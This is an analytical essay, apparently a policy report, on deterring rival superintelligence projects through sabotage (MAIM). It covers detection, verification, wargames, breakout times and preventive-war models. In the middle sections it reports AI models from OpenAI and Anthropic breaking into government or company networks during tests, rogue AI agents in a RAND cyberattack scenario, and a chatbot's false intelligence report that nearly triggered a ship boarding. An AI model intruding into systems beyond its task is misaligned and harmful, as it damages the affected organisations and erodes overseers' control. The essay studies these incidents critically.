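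Treating the attacks as an early case of MAIM would be a mistake. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose economic costs, learn what role the sites played in military operations and disrupt daily life. None of these aims involves stopping superintelligence. Iran was also already at war, and the targets were within range of cheap drones. A peacetime Chinese strike on data centres in the American interior would have to cover a much greater distance and would target a nuclear-armed country.

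### Hardening

Owners who protect their AI projects weaken MAIM, but the strongest protection is slow to build. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, so one that normally takes two years would take six to ten. This favours deterrence in the near term, because a country that began digging in 2027 would gain little protection before the 2030s, while its rivals might be building faster on the surface.

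Owners can also take faster measures, such as spreading work over more sites, adding air defences and improving computer security. Tom's Hardware reports that the Emirates is considering underground data centres, a sign that the attacks have already encouraged hardening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience as a source of stability, the opposite of MAIM's advice.

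AI developers also have ordinary reasons to protect themselves. Delaney suggests that a government favouring MAIM should not pursue the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what it is doing and have less need for missiles. But a laboratory open to Chinese intelligence may also be open to criminals, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. It is hard to see how a company could stay vulnerable only to responsible governments.

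### The will to use sabotage

The attack that MAIM threatens might itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so sabotage, like a nuclear threat, could put China's own cities at risk. A missile strike on a data centre would also be an attack on a normal business activity. RUSI explains that even when a data centre serves both armies and civilians, the law requires an attacker to show that the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm, which is hard because the attacker usually can't know who is using the building.

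Hendrycks and Khoja regard an attempt at total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments grasp what is at stake, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may change, but nobody can plan when. Delaney thinks a rival could show it is serious by escalating gradually rather than jumping from words to missiles.

The ladder helps MAIM only if at least one response on it is both believable and strong enough to stop a large project. A rival will readily believe a threat of covert sabotage, because states already carry it out, but it is the response least likely to stop such a project. Missile strikes on many sites might stop one for a year or more, but that threat is the hardest to believe in peacetime. In late 2026, a large cyberattack comes closest to meeting both requirements, but no state has publicly shown that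 it could halt a frontier project this way.

### Whether the cost outweighs the prize

Rehman and colleagues object that giving up an AI programme costs a country about as much as having it sabotaged, since the country loses the programme either way. It might as well continue and hope. A small calculation shows when this holds. Let K be the value of the AI industry that a country keeps if it stays below the red line, G the extra gain from reaching superintelligence, and q the chance that sabotage destroys everything first. Continuing is better on average if

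(1 − q)(K + G) > K, or q < G / (K + G).

If obeying the red line means giving up all advanced AI, K is zero, and only sabotage that is certain to succeed would deter. If the country may keep an ordinary AI industry worth 10 and the prize is worth 100, sabotage needs a 91% chance of success. If the industry is worth 50, the required chance falls to 67%. MAIM therefore works better with a narrow red line that permits a lot of valuable work, but a narrow line is also easier to approach without crossing.

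The formula leaves out a leader's fear of losing control of superintelligence, which makes deterrence easier by lowering the value of the prize. It also leaves out the suspicion that the other side is racing in secret, which makes deterrence harder because the leader then expects less from staying below the line. Abecassis thinks this suspicion is so strong that the threat of delay alone could not deter, and that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, with a greater risk of war.

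Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to continue. Threats aimed at recursion would push its researchers towards safer methods, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused all negotiation and accepted the damage, other governments would learn its intentions. These benefits are real, but they come from slowing a rival and learning its intentions rather than from deterring it.

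### Whether leaders would respond

Deterrence requires leaders to consider what they could lose, but they don't have to be perfectly rational. Abecassis thinks caution could help, since a government may refuse a gamble with a good average return if the government is likely to lose a huge investment. But he warns that private companies lead AI development, and a government may let them continue because it fears that any interference would make it lose the race.

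In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower AI development or supported the call. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, argues that China also sees no way to slow down while it is slightly behind. He compares the two countries to drivers in a game of chicken, who will crash unless one swerves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against everyone's interests, including the likely winner's, and that carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative. Deterrence depends less on whether they are right than on whether the leaders in charge agree with them.

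The American government can at least act quickly when it wants to. Persuasion reports that in 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both models. So Washington could probably make a company obey a red line. But leaders don't believe that a rival would sabotage American AI, or that this would be worse than slowing down.

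### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is in practice, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose its place as a great power, or its ruling party to fall, if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down and not risk a world war. Multiplying gives

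0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

He gives reasons on both sides of each judgement. China watches American AI closely, but many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. China would not trust American promises to respect its sovereignty, but it might copy or steal American models instead of attacking, since that would be safer. American voters would want to avoid a nuclear war, but giving in could look weak.

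By Delaney's definitions, the first two judgements are enough to produce a six-month delay, so the probability of that delay is 42%. The 25% figure is lower because it also requires the United States to back down afterwards. The second judgement counts only attacks that take place, so the estimate leaves out the case in which the United States holds back because it expects to be attacked, which would be deterrence at its most successful. The estimate also excludes the chance that the arrangement lasts for years, which Delaney treats as a separate question that depends on verification.

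Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. Raising all three by 15 percentage points gives 48%, and lowering them by the same amount gives 11%. Events since he wrote support both higher and lower estimates. Faster AI progress gives China more reason to worry, and Iran has shown that a state at war will attack data centres. But the small gap between Chinese and American models strengthens the case for catching up by other means. Mazarr's account of Chinese thinking is also a reason to put the first figure below 70% for now.

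### How soon the requirements could be in place

The estimates in the table suggest that states could set up a crude form of MAIM within a year. A government that started in January 2027 could define a red line, announce it and prepare limited sabotage by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, so even this crude version might be ready only just in time. If slower forecasts are right, it would be ready years before it was needed.

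A version with inspections would take much longer. Defining a line would take six to twelve months and negotiating and setting up inspections another two to five years, for a total of two and a half to six years. The inspections would therefore be in place between mid-2029 and early 2033. Talks about what the line means could take place at the same time. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections would come later. But if the fast forecasts are right, the crude version would have to work alone during the most dangerous years. It would depend on how well intelligence agencies could recognise a breakthrough from outside and how quickly their governments could act on what they found.

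## Detecting a rival's breakthrough and responding in time

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project has to collect signs that something has changed, work out what they mean, and establish who is responsible. It then has to decide what to do, act, and check whether the action worked. Suppose that on 1 January a laboratory in country B hands its research over to AI agents without announcing it. Country A regards such a handover as crossing its red line. A's response time and B's breakout time both start that day.

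### Collecting signs

A's intelligence services can follow the physical side of B's work fairly well. Satellites photograph construction sites, cooling equipment and new power lines, and infrared images show which buildings give off heat. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so its owner must deal with grid operators and suppliers who keep records. Advanced chips come from a few factories. Customs data and company accounts give a rough idea of who bought them, though smuggling and rented foreign data centres make the count less certain.

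A rival's breakthrough may produce no change that outsiders can see. The same chips in the same buildings can train a model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI researchers, and the electricity bill may look much the same. Better algorithms consist of some code and the knowledge of a few dozen people. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. If the share of research done by AI climbs from 60% to 95% over a year, even people inside the laboratory might disagree about when the breakthrough happened.

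In a 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that the difficulty of detecting a rival's breakthrough in time is a critical weakness in MAIM. States mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, but advances in algorithms, model design and the efficient use of data may matter just as much. A burst of progress could be over before analysts understood it. States would also have to monitor at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, and more in Europe and China. Spying also raises tension, because a state that can monitor a rival's research can also steal it.

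Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models, and it surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Anyone who only counted data centres had little reason to expect it. Arnold suggests that American officials could also make the opposite mistake. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, they might take this for a surge towards superintelligence and activate their sabotage plans.

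Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely on espionage until inspections are in place. American laboratories have lax security, so China could plausibly spy on them. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, but they publish many of their models, which American analysts can study. DeepSeek is also a weaker example of a breakthrough without warning than it looks, because the company had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and the underlying model in December. Most people paid these releases too little attention. A research effort big enough to overtake every rival would also probably need a great many chips to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments.

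This reply gives good reason to think a state could find the few projects worth watching, but much weaker reason to think it could tell what stage a project had reached, which is what A needs to know. A might get its first useful sign at the end of April, when an informant reports that B's laboratory has stopped hiring junior researchers but is using more computing power than ever.

### Working out what they mean and who is responsible

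The informant's report could have an innocent explanation, such as the laboratory saving money on staff or preparing to launch a popular product. A's analysts also can't settle the matter by looking for one decisive event. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that lawmakers and security experts at one meeting broadly agreed that the risks of advanced AI do not depend on a single technological milestone.

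Assessment is hard even with inside access. METR, for example, changed its mind more than once while studying Anthropic. Foreign analysts would have much less information, so reaching a judgment in two months would be fast.

A also has to know whose project it is. A company can rent chips in a third country through a subsidiary, and the company's own government may not know how it is using them. If the first sign is a hostile act, such as a break-in at one of A's own laboratories, there are more suspects. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that it would be obvious who launched a large missile strike, but it might not be clear who carried out a covert attack.

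Since 2026, the possible sources of a cyberattack have included AI systems that nobody told to attack. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article, recalls that during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software broke into other companies' networks during routine tests. A government that found such an intrusion in its own systems could easily mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

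### Deciding

By the start of July, A's analysts are confident enough to brief their government. The research organisation RAND has rehearsed such meetings in a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which 10 to 16 people, whom RAND selects for their careers and knowledge, usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players respond to reports of a crisis in the first turn and to an update in the second, and recommend a course of action to the president. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, ran a scenario about an AI-generated virus ten times with a total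 of 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts.

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI safety were open to trading some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

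Two advisers could read the same intelligence and recommend opposite policies because one thought the country had weeks to respond and the other thought it had years. Such disagreement could slow the response and weaken deterrence, since a rival can't be expected to know how the country would react if its own officials don't know.

Beliefs about who was responsible had a similar effect in another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times. It begins when an unknown attacker launches a massive cyberattack on the United States. About a week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it. Smith and colleagues report that players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many doubted that the government could analyse the attack quickly, because most AI experts work for private companies and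 the owners of the affected networks hold much of the information. They wanted a response plan written before any crisis, and thought the United States had none.

RAND's exercises can't show how long a real government would take to decide, because RAND sets the timetable, names the culprit in the second turn, and asks for recommendations that have no real consequences. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about and how much of that debate they could have before a crisis.

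### Acting and checking the result

Suppose A's government takes a month to decide on sabotage and its hackers take another month to carry it out. This timeline is realistic only if the hackers already have access to the right systems. B's engineers might unknowingly remove that access with a routine update, and finding another way in could take months. A could deliver a diplomatic demand faster, but the demand would warn B and might give it a reason to hurry.

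To confirm that B's research programme has stopped, A would have to repeat the first step, which took four months when the programme started. Conditions would also be worse, because B now knows that it has an enemy. B might move the work to other data centres, as Amazon's customers did after the Iranian strikes, or exaggerate the damage to avoid a second attack.

### Breakout time

The idea of comparing response time with breakout time comes from nuclear diplomacy. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States and its partners aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Before the agreement, they estimated that Iran was two to three months away.

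Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the work its centrifuges can do in a year. Producing that material from natural uranium takes about 5,000 standard units of work. Iran's basic centrifuge did a little under one unit a year, and the nuclear agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, which gives a breakout time of about a year. The 19,000 or so centrifuges Iran had installed before the agreement would have needed three or four months. Starting with partly enriched uranium would have shortened the time further, so the agreement also required Iran to give up about 98% of its enriched stock. Inspectors had regular access to the main sites and would probably have noticed a violation there within weeks, leaving most of the year for a response.

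Iran would then have needed more time to turn the material into a weapon, so the year was a cautious measure. That margin shrank after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran resumed enriching uranium to higher levels. By 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

The same comparison works for AI, and limits on chips could lengthen a breakout much as limits on centrifuges did. Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, but a country can't remove its researchers' knowledge that way. The length of an AI breakout is also harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much research separates an automated laboratory from superintelligence, while physicists know how much work it takes to enrich uranium.

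In the invented case, A's response takes 4 months for detection, 2 for assessment, 1 for the decision and 1 for the action:

4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 months.

If B needs 12 months to break out, A finishes its response at the end of August with four months to spare, perhaps enough to check the result and try again. If detection takes 10 months instead of four, A finishes after 14 months, two months too late. If breakout takes only three weeks, A fails even if it detects the crossing immediately, because the other steps take four months.

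A might also misjudge the breakout time because, unlike a centrifuge, an AI research programme can speed up as it works. Suppose B has 12 months of research left at its January speed, but AI doubles that speed every three months. After T months, B has completed

(3 / ln 2) × (2^(T/3) − 1)

months' worth of research at the original speed. This reaches 12 when T is about 5.7. A thinks it has four months to spare but is more than two months late.

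To finish responding within 12 months, A has to notice the crossing within eight. If its chance of noticing is the same each month and the average wait is four months, the probability of waiting longer than eight is e^(−8/4), or about 14%. So about one breakout in seven would succeed, even though the average wait is only half the limit. With an average wait of ten months, A would still have about a 55% chance of noticing in time. That might be enough to discourage a cautious rival, but not one that expected an enormous gain.

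### Verification and how long it takes to prepare

Inspections could shorten detection, the longest step in A's response. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why states would find inspections harder to accept for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear work needs distinctive plants and has a narrow range of uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets.

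Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on watermarks, separate hardware or other standards to make military AI recognisable. Companies might join to earn more from government customers or avoid exclusion from markets. These standards could help verify limits on weapons, but they would do little to reveal a research breakthrough, since a laboratory could automate its own research entirely with civilian systems.

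Other proposals would monitor chips, training and staff more directly. The preparation times below are rough estimates, not published figures. They include time for negotiation and assume that both governments want the scheme to work.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it needs first | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with spot checks | How many chips a country has, and where | Sales records and visits to data centres | 1–2 years |
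| Interviews and whistleblower channels | How much of the research AI does | Legal protection that staff trust | 1–2 years |
| Power and network meters | Whether many chips are working on one job | Devices that neither side can secretly alter | 2–3 years |
| Saved snapshots of training | Whether a training run matches its description | Secure software and trials by both sides | 2–4 years |
| Monitoring built into chips | What kind of work each chip does | New chips, and time to replace old ones | 4 years or more |

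The snapshots follow an idea that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's parameters during training. Inspectors could later choose some of these copies and rerun short stretches of training to check whether the declared code and data lead from one copy to the next. They wouldn't have to watch the whole run, but the developer would have to let them use its code and data under secure conditions.

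This would be good for catching a secret training run. It would be much less useful for detecting B's change on 1 January, because a laboratory can automate its research by running a model it has already trained. Interviews would come closest to detecting such a change, but they depend on employees being willing to talk.

If inspections cut detection time from four months to one, A's response would take five months, just fast enough for a breakout of 5.7 months but far too slow for one of three weeks. The Iran agreement allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute over access to a suspicious site. Under the same rule for AI, inspectors could arrive after a three-week breakout had finished.

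### A false alarm over a Chinese ship

A government can also respond sooner by spending less time on assessment, but it will make more mistakes. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American operation nearly went ahead because of such a mistake, according to a CNN report published on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

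Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found the error and called off the operation.

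CNN relied on four anonymous sources. One of them said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that a Pentagon official declined to discuss the case with the site but said the department was committed to rigorous verification. Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) reports the same response and adds that China had not yet commented.

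The later articles all rely on CNN's report, so they don't corroborate it. The sequence of events is specific enough to be believable, but the claim about how close the two countries came to war is one source's opinion. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to become a fight and the fight to become a nuclear war, and nothing CNN reported makes either step likely.

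The mistake happened in the assessment, and officials checked the report only when the operation was about to begin. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Officials also said that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI output. In an interview with the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Shen Yi of Fudan University also warned about putting speed before verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). One of CNN's sources said this was not the only such error, but nobody has published a count, so we can't tell from this incident how common false alarms are.

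False alarms can outnumber real ones even when analysts are good at their work. Suppose that 2% of the suspicious projects A examines are real breakouts, and that its analysts raise the alarm for 90% of the real ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

If a second team with the same error rates agrees, the chance rises to about 87%. A has time to wait a few weeks for that team if the breakout takes 12 months, but probably not if it takes three weeks. The chance rises this much only if the second team works independently. The Chinese ship report went through AI twice, but the second pass only made the first answer look more official.

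The ship was an easier case than a laboratory would be in one respect, because a boarding party could have inspected its cargo. If A wrongly sabotaged B's laboratory, A could not tell from the damage alone that it had made a mistake, and B would have good reason to expect another attack.

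## The danger of attack while the balance is shifting

A state can attack a rival's AI project without miscalculating. If it correctly expects the rival to become much stronger, it may prefer fighting now to any settlement the rival would keep. The temptation to attack is greatest while power is shifting quickly, which is also when states would still be trying to build a deterrent.

### Why a rising state's promises fail

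War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Researchers have mostly attributed wars to hidden information, because states bluff about their strength or misjudge each other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that war can be rational even when both sides know everything relevant.

A rising state that is still weak would like to avoid war by promising its rival a generous share of whatever they are competing for. Once it is strong, though, it will want to break that promise, and no higher authority can make it keep it. The declining state foresees this. It will fight if the share its rival would still choose to give once strong is worth less than what it could win by fighting today.

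A version with two periods makes this concrete. Suppose the states are dividing a prize worth 1 in each period. If the declining state fights in the first period, it wins with probability p₁ and pays a cost c₁. The winner keeps the prize in both periods, so fighting is worth 2p₁ − c₁. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, 1, in the first period. In the second, the rising state will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is p₂ − c₂, or nothing if fighting has become pointless for the declining state. So the declining state attacks if

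2p₁ − c₁ > 1 + max(0, p₂ − c₂).

| Case | p₁ | c₁ | p₂ | c₂ | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast shift, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Attack |
| Slow shift, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Wait |
| Fast shift, costly war | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |

If power shifts quickly and war would do little damage, both states would still prefer a settlement that gave the declining state 1.3 and the rising state 0.7, since the rising state can expect at most 0.6 from fighting. But the rising state can give up only 1 in the first period. It would have to promise the other 0.3 in the second, when the declining state would be too weak to enforce the promise.

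The speed of the shift matters because it determines how much strength the declining state loses before the two sides next bargain. With the costs in the first two rows, that state attacks only if its chance of winning will fall from 70% to below 30%. If the cost of war, c₁, is 0.4 or higher, attacking is worth no more than waiting, however far the state's chance of winning will fall.

Powell's own version has no final period. The rising state's chance of winning jumps once, by Δ, and war destroys a fraction d of everything the states could have shared. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when

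Δ(1 − d) > d.

A war that destroys 20% of the prize is worth starting only to prevent a jump in power of more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half the prize, the jump would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. On this reasoning, no shift in power could justify an all-out nuclear war.

An attack on a data centre, however, carries only a risk of nuclear war. If that risk is 10% and the war would destroy 90% of the prize, the expected loss is 9% of the prize, and a jump of about 10 points would justify the attack. So nuclear weapons discourage a limited attack much less than an invasion, unless leaders think it is likely to escalate.

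AI could also increase the prize. In the costly war above, the declining state waits when the second period's prize is worth 1. If it expects AI to raise that prize to 3, attacking is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3, while waiting is worth only 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. A leader who expects explosive growth may therefore accept a war that they would avoid if they expected ordinary growth.

Powell describes two further routes to war. The first can occur even when the rival isn't growing stronger. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f and being struck first lowers it by f, then agreeing to talk gives the other side a chance to strike first. When 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction destroyed by war, neither side can safely give the other that chance. With 20% destruction, this happens once f passes 12.5 points, and cyberattacks that depend on surprise could raise f further. In the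 second route, a state may attack because it decides that maintaining a deterrent forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once.

### How likely an attack on an AI project is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AGI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists its variables in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025): the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A leader who thinks conflict is inevitable expects to get nothing in the second period without fighting.

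They judge the absolute probability of war to be low. It is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and to give a lasting benefit to whoever gets it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

The revised version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also retains the finding that an attack is relatively more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This runs against most discussion of the subject, but it fits the two-period model. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works and may have a better chance of winning, while a state that is behind would be risking war over something that might never arrive. The United States may therefore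 need to worry about its own temptation to attack as well as China's.

Other writers are more worried. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette's work at the low extreme of published views on preventive conflict and that of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. They point out that a rival might act on the mere belief that American AI threatened its survival, and might then accept even a risk of nuclear war. American promises might not help much. The losses from breaking a promise might be serious today but look trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer, and the leaders who made the promise might be replaced or change their minds.

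But the same rival might not know whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether Washington would use it to destroy other governments. In the earlier case of a fast shift and a war with small losses, the declining state might likewise be unsure that the shift will happen. If its chance of winning will fall to 10% with probability q and otherwise stay at 70%, waiting is worth 1 + 0.6(1 − q). Attacking is worth 1.2, so it is better only if q is above two thirds. A rival that gave each of Patell and Guest's three possibilities an independent 80% chance would put the probability of all three at about 51%, and would therefore wait.

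That threshold would be hard to reach with the intelligence available to states. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that information about a rival's AI progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see danger in the same uncertainty because it could lead both sides to expect to win. States cannot count AI capability as they count aircraft, and they may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised their systems.

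Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that an attack would interrupt American research that China might prefer to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. However, Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power, which is some evidence against such doubts.

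Burdette and Demelash's judgement still seems right for open war between the United States and China, because their nuclear forces would make it so destructive. It is less reassuring about sabotage, which is less risky and easier to deny. They also wrote before METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic, and a government that took that finding seriously would expect power to shift faster than it expected in 2025.

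### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives some leader a reason to attack and deterrence then fails. He focuses on the failure of deterrence and groups the possible remedies into three strategies.

"Protect and preempt" is a form of deterrence by denial. A country can hide its AI facilities, defend them, strengthen them or keep spare capacity elsewhere. It can also attack the rival's weapons first, though this could start the war it is trying to avoid. Protection doesn't depend on a credible threat, but most of its cost comes at the beginning. It also has to be fairly complete, because an attacker will choose whatever is left exposed. A cyberattack may cost so little that even a poor chance of success doesn't deter the attacker.

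"Threaten and respond" is deterrence by punishment. The United States and China already have forces that could punish a large strike. Small or covert attacks are harder to deter this way, because the attacker may hope to stay anonymous or may not believe that the victim would risk escalation. Mueller mentions that a country could make its threats more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, but MAIM's supporters want those targets kept away from civilians.

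A "reassure and reward" strategy makes peace more attractive. The two countries could share some technology, let each other see more of their work, or leave their own AI open to attack as a guarantee of good behaviour. Mueller notes that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AGI race. Rewards work best if they continue only while the recipient behaves well. A single large concession has the weakness Powell identified, because the recipient can take it and attack later.

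These strategies partly conflict. Protecting data centres removes a vulnerability that might have reassured a rival, and sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also improve the rival's ability to attack. Mueller finds fewer drawbacks in spare capacity and better ways of identifying attackers, since neither is much of a threat to anyone.

These measures also take different amounts of time. The threat to punish a large attack exists already. Companies could add spare capacity over months or years, though this would make them somewhat less efficient, but building underground sites would take much longer. Reassurance may be slower still, because reputations change slowly and foreign governments will notice whatever confirms their suspicions. So a state that expects a dangerous shift by 2028 would have to rely mostly on the threat of retaliation, which is weakest against the small and deniable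 attacks that Mueller considers hardest to prevent.

His one recommendation that would take no time to carry out is for the leading country to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its military power. He doubts that the American government could do much about this, because AI companies attract investment by making such claims. Clark sees a related dilemma. Leaders need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but the more they believe in it, the more reason they may see to attack.

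### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals can do or intend to do. They then assume the worst about each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten this period. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise, which could help them avoid some misunderstandings.

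Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes governments and competing companies can observe roughly how capable new models are and how much computing power went into them, though not the code or training data. She also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so her "faster" race might still be slower than the current one.

Miles Brundage, by contrast, thinks speed itself creates danger, because competitors will neglect safety and governments won't have time to adapt. Companies that once kept finished models back for many months now often describe outside testing lasting days or weeks, and three leading developers have said they may relax their safeguards if others do. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of diplomacy and new ideas about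 deterrence. AI might not allow that much time, and a state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might attack on incomplete information.

The disagreement is partly about how much speed raises the annual risk of war. If a slow race lasts ten years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A fast race that lasts two years is safer if its annual risk is below about 4.9%. Kreps would be right if speed doubled the annual risk, and Brundage would be right if speed multiplied it by ten. Nobody has good estimates of the annual risk for either kind of race.

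Powell's work gives a reason to side with Brundage on preventive attack specifically. The same shift in power happens faster in a shorter race, which strengthens the incentive to attack, and openness doesn't remove that incentive. Powell's historical example is Britain, which made concessions before the Second World War while its government was unsure how much Hitler wanted. As the government became more certain, it became more willing to fight, because it had learned that nothing it could accept would satisfy him.

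Better information about AI could have a similar effect. The reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and METR in late 2026 came close to the moderate openness that Kreps assumed, and some forecasters moved their dates earlier in response. A foreign government reading the same reports could reasonably conclude that it had less time than it thought. Openness would calm a rival if it showed that the lead was small or that AI was spreading slowly, but it could alarm one if it showed a fast takeoff.

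Kreps's argument is stronger when applied to accidents and misunderstandings than to preventive attack. A government that can see a rival's real capabilities is less likely to mistake a commercial project for a secret military one. But that benefit comes from openness, and states could get it without racing.

### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

States have faced this choice before, when a rival was trying to build nuclear weapons. In 2010, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a dataset of the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two had fought before, if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. Governments that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious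 consequences.

The dataset covers only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it can't show what a state would risk against a nuclear-armed AI leader. It includes American debates about attacking the Soviet and Chinese programmes, but the United States attacked neither. In 1994, the United States also considered bombing a North Korean reactor. North Korea had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but its artillery could have killed many people in Seoul. The United States chose to negotiate, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

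The attacks that did take place bought very different amounts of time.

| Attack | Immediate damage | Delay | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Destroyed a reactor before it started running | Disputed; Iraq was close to a weapons capability within a decade | A larger, secret programme |
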